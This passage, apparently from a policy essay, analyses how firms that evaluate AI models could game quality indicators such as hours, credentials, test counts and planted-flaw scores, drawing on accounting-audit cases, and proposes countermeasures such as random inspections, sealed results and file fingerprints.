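Technology companies often buy a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's opinion on their controls over customers' data. Many customers ask for one before buying software, so a company may want the report quickly and care little about the work behind it.

In 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve, a start-up that uses AI to automate compliance work, of exploiting this demand. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the client claimed that Delve produced fake compliance reports, achieved its speed by skipping major requirements, and used supposedly American auditors that were fronts for dubious foreign certifiers. Delve's founders deny the allegations and call them a "coordinated smear campaign" that relies on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*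 adds that the allegations include identical audit reports, which Delve attributes to standard industry templates.

Delve disputes the allegations, so the case is not proof of gaming. Its explanation plausibly accounts for the wording, because honest financial auditors also use almost identical wording. Identical judgements about different companies would be much harder to explain.

The AICPA, which oversees reviews of this work, has told its reviewers to look for such signs. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which does not mention Delve, says that some accounting firms rely too heavily on outside software platforms. The warning signs it lists include unreasonably short timelines and identical risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures across clients. A single file may look good on its own, so reviewers who suspect a problem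 may select about five engagements from different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports. An inspector of AI evaluators could do the same with a few evaluations of different models.

### Ranking the indicators for AI

The table ranks nine indicators from easiest to hardest to game, based on how much gaming would cost the evaluator and how likely someone would be to notice. The order is a judgement about AI evaluations, and the last column shows which rankings have some evidence from other trades and which rest only on reasoning.

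| Indicator | Cheapest way to game it | Cost to the evaluator | What would reveal it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declared access | List access that came too late to use | Almost nothing | Logs of when and how often the evaluator used it | Reasoning |
| 2. Turnaround | Skip work to be quick, or hold a finished report to seem careful | Nothing, or a delay | Dates on transcripts and drafts | Mostly reasoning; AICPA warnings about speed |
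| 3. Number of tests | Reword the same questions | A little computing power | A check for near-duplicates | Reasoning |
| 4. Number of findings | Split one flaw into several, or add trivial ones | A few hours of writing | Grouping by cause, with rules on severity set in advance | Reasoning |
| 5. Credentials | Share exam answers, or name experts who barely took part | Minutes, plus the risk of a penalty | Supervised exams; hours for each named expert | Evidence from accounting |
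| 6. Hours | Add paperwork, or record time nobody worked | Wages, or the risk of a false record | Comparison with transcripts and code changes | Some evidence from accounting |
| 7. Agreement with other evaluators | Copy their methods or wait for their results | Little, if their work is visible | Sealed results; flaws that the usual method misses | Reasoning |
| 8. Inspection results | Improve only the files likely to be inspected | Extra work on a few files | Random choice after the files are locked | Evidence from accounting |
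| 9. Planted-flaw scores | Learn the flaws in advance | High, unless someone leaks them | New flaws, sound models and blind tests | Reasoning, plus evidence from laboratories |

### Access, turnaround and counts

Exaggerating an evaluator's access makes the developer look open and the evaluator look thorough, so neither has a reason to correct the other. If the developer provides the model's weights on the last afternoon of the evaluation, the evaluator can truthfully list them in its report. A log would show that nobody used the weights, but the developer would normally hold that log, so the contract would need to let an inspector see it.

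Turnaround time can mislead in either direction. Developers want reports before their release dates, so an evaluator can win business by being fast and save money by doing less. If readers started to distrust fast reports, an evaluator could do three days of work and wait a month before delivering the report. A very short turnaround would therefore be a useful warning only until evaluators started delaying their reports.

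Evaluators can easily increase the number of test items because an AI model can reword a question a thousand times in minutes. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, made by writing 20 versions of each of 50 questions, and results on versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula used earlier for correlated auditors, each group of 20 provides as much information as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent items, so the whole test provides as much as about 95. This padding would be easier to see if evaluators published the number of separate questions beside the number of items.

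The number of findings is harder to inflate, because a developer will usually dispute a serious criticism. But it may not object to trivial ones, which make the report look tough and distract readers from the worst problem. An evaluator can also turn one weakness into five findings by describing five prompts that exploit it. If clients avoid evaluators who report many problems, however, evaluators will leave findings out, much as garages in New York passed cars that should have failed inspection. Anyone using this indicator would need to know whether evaluators had more reason to add findings or to omit them.

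A developer can also manipulate the results without the evaluator's help by hiring several evaluators in confidence and publishing only the most favourable report. If a model has a serious flaw and each of three evaluators independently has a 50% chance of missing it, the chance that at least one gives the model a clean report is 87.5%, even if all three work honestly. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A public register that listed each engagement before testing started would let readers see that two of the three reports were missing.

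### Hours and credentials

An evaluator that charges by the hour earns more and looks more thorough if it inflates its hours, but the developer pays the bill and will probably complain. Under a flat fee, the developer has no such reason to check, and the evaluator can record hours it didn't work. AI tools can also produce long, plausible documentation with almost no human work. An inspector could ask what happened in the recorded hours and expect to find transcripts, code or interview notes from each week.

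Even accurately reported hours may be spent on the wrong work. If a regulator published the time spent on biological weapons tests, evaluators would probably move hours to those tests from work on less visible risks. The experiment on trade receivables suggests they might do this even if they thought the other risks were greater.

Credentials help the evaluator when it bids for work, and the developer when it announces who tested its model. An evaluator could list a well-known virologist on its team page in return for two hours of advice. Publishing how many hours each senior person worked would easily expose this. Accreditation exams would need supervision, and a practical task would be better than multiple-choice questions because candidates couldn't pass it by memorizing a leaked answer key. But a practical task also loses its value once earlier candidates describe the solution.

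### Agreement, inspections and planted flaws

An evaluator that disagrees with its competitors has to explain why, and may look incompetent even if it is right. If a regulator rewarded agreement, the safest strategy for an evaluator would be to run the usual benchmarks with the usual settings and drop unusual results. Developers would gain if the dropped results included a criticism that only one evaluator had made. Independent evaluators should sometimes disagree, so rewarding agreement could do more damage than not measuring it. An organiser could stop evaluators from copying each other by having them submit sealed results on the same day. It could also include a model with a flaw that the standard method misses, to catch evaluators that merely follow that method.

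Inspection results are harder to manipulate, but the KPMG case shows that a firm may still try. An AI evaluator would probably take the most care with the files from its best-known engagements. It might also write its reasons for discarding test runs long after discarding them. To prevent this, evaluators could submit a cryptographic fingerprint of each file on the day they deliver the report. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, but it doesn't reveal the contents. The fingerprint would not help if the evaluator had never saved the discarded runs, but an inspector could compare the number of runs in the file with the developer's records of how the evaluator used the model.

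Planted-flaw scores are the hardest to inflate as long as the flaws are new, because the evaluator has to find them. Reusing flaws makes inflation easier. Suppose an evaluator that normally finds half of planted flaws is tested on 20, and has learned about eight of them from an earlier client. It will find those eight and about six of the other 12, for a score of about 70%. The organiser can detect the leak by scoring old and new flaws separately. If none had leaked and all were equally hard to find, the 14 flaws found would include all eight old ones only about 2% of the time.

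An evaluator might also learn to recognise the traces that planting a flaw leaves in a model. Its score would rise, and it might call this better detection, but it would be no better at finding flaws that arise naturally. Planting flaws in several ways, as suggested earlier, would make the traces harder to learn.

The developer may also gain from a false score. A developer that prefers a lenient evaluator would want that evaluator to have an excellent record, and could tell it which version contains the planted flaw. An organiser should therefore tell as few of the developer's staff as possible about the flaw.

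### Making gaming harder

Random selection prevents an evaluator from predicting which work an inspector will examine and doing only that work carefully. Suppose an evaluator has ten engagements a year, and careful work costs an extra $8,000 on each. If it can predict which one the inspector will examine, it can pass by spending $8,000. If the inspector chooses at random after all ten are finished, the evaluator has to spend $80,000 to be sure of passing.

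An evaluator facing random inspections may still risk doing careless work. If careful work always passes inspection and careless work always fails, inspecting one engagement in ten makes careful work pay only when a bad finding would cost the evaluator more than $80,000 in fines or lost business. Inspecting three in ten lowers that figure to about $27,000. Random inspections therefore need to be frequent or carry serious penalties to deter careless work.

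After the account-level experiment, its researchers suggested that regulators do more random inspections. Random samples also show how good the work is overall. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* warns that deficiencies in audits not chosen at random may be unrepresentative, so correcting them may not improve the rest of a firm's work. But random inspections use time on engagements where little could go wrong. For AI, an inspector could examine every evaluation of the most dangerous models, choose randomly among the rest, and publish the two sets of results separately.

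Unannounced checks have the best supporting evidence, since they were part of the successful package in Gujarat. They suit work that an inspector can recheck quickly, such as the scoring of a sample of transcripts. They would be more disruptive for interviews with the developer's staff, and an evaluator would notice if an inspector asked the developer for access. An evaluator could agree at the start to let an inspector copy its working files at any time, so that no separate request is needed.

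Keeping test items secret stops evaluators from preparing for particular questions, but it also stops outsiders from finding errors in the test. The best compromise is probably to publish items after use and replace them with new ones. Replacing items adds to the cost of the test each year. It also makes scores harder to compare over time, unless the organiser keeps a few secret items from one year to the next. Insiders can also leak secret items, since the KPMG lists came from inside the regulator. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit roles. An inspecting body would need similar rules for staff who leave to join an evaluator.

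A regulator could also change the indicators from year to year, or wait until the work is finished to choose which ones to publish. Evaluators would then have less reason to focus on the published figure and neglect everything else. But this would only spread effort across measurable activities, and would not protect those that no indicator covers. Evaluators could also fairly complain that they did not know how they would be judged. Keeping one or two indicators fixed would let readers follow trends, but those indicators would remain open to gaming.

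Brundage and colleagues say that audit criteria need protection against gaming, and want evaluators to be free to define their own metrics. That freedom lets an evaluator respond to a developer that has prepared for a standard test, but it also lets a careless evaluator choose a measure on which its work looks good. Brundage and colleagues therefore also propose a body like the PCAOB as an "auditor of auditors", with the power to revoke accreditation. That power would discourage careless work but also give evaluators a strong reason to game whatever the body measured.

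### Disclosure without a reward

Some people would publish indicators without attaching rewards or penalties to them, which is roughly the view the PCAOB took of its metrics. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports this approach, because an evaluator has no reason to move effort from other work to improve a figure that does not affect its income. An evaluator that gains nothing from long hours may also explain honestly why an engagement was short.

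The weakness of this view is that a regulator cannot stop readers from rewarding good scores themselves. Investors wanted the PCAOB's metrics partly so that audit firms would compete for clients on quality. Brundage and colleagues similarly want funders to pay for and publish independent assessments of auditor quality. Evaluators would know that developers read those assessments before hiring anyone.

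Keeping an indicator private does not prevent gaming either. Staff at the accounting firms cheated on internal training exams because they had to pass them. The incentive to game an indicator comes from having a job, fee or reputation that depends on the result, so an indicator that a regulator uses privately to grant accreditation could attract more gaming than a public one that few people use.

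A more promising arrangement is for evaluators to give their figures on hours, access and staffing in confidence to researchers who play no part in hiring or accreditation. The researchers could compare these figures with each evaluator's results on planted flaws and publish the overall pattern without naming anyone. This would show which indicators predict detection while evaluators still had little reason to distort them. The researchers would need to repeat the comparison after developers started using the indicators, because some might no longer predict detection.
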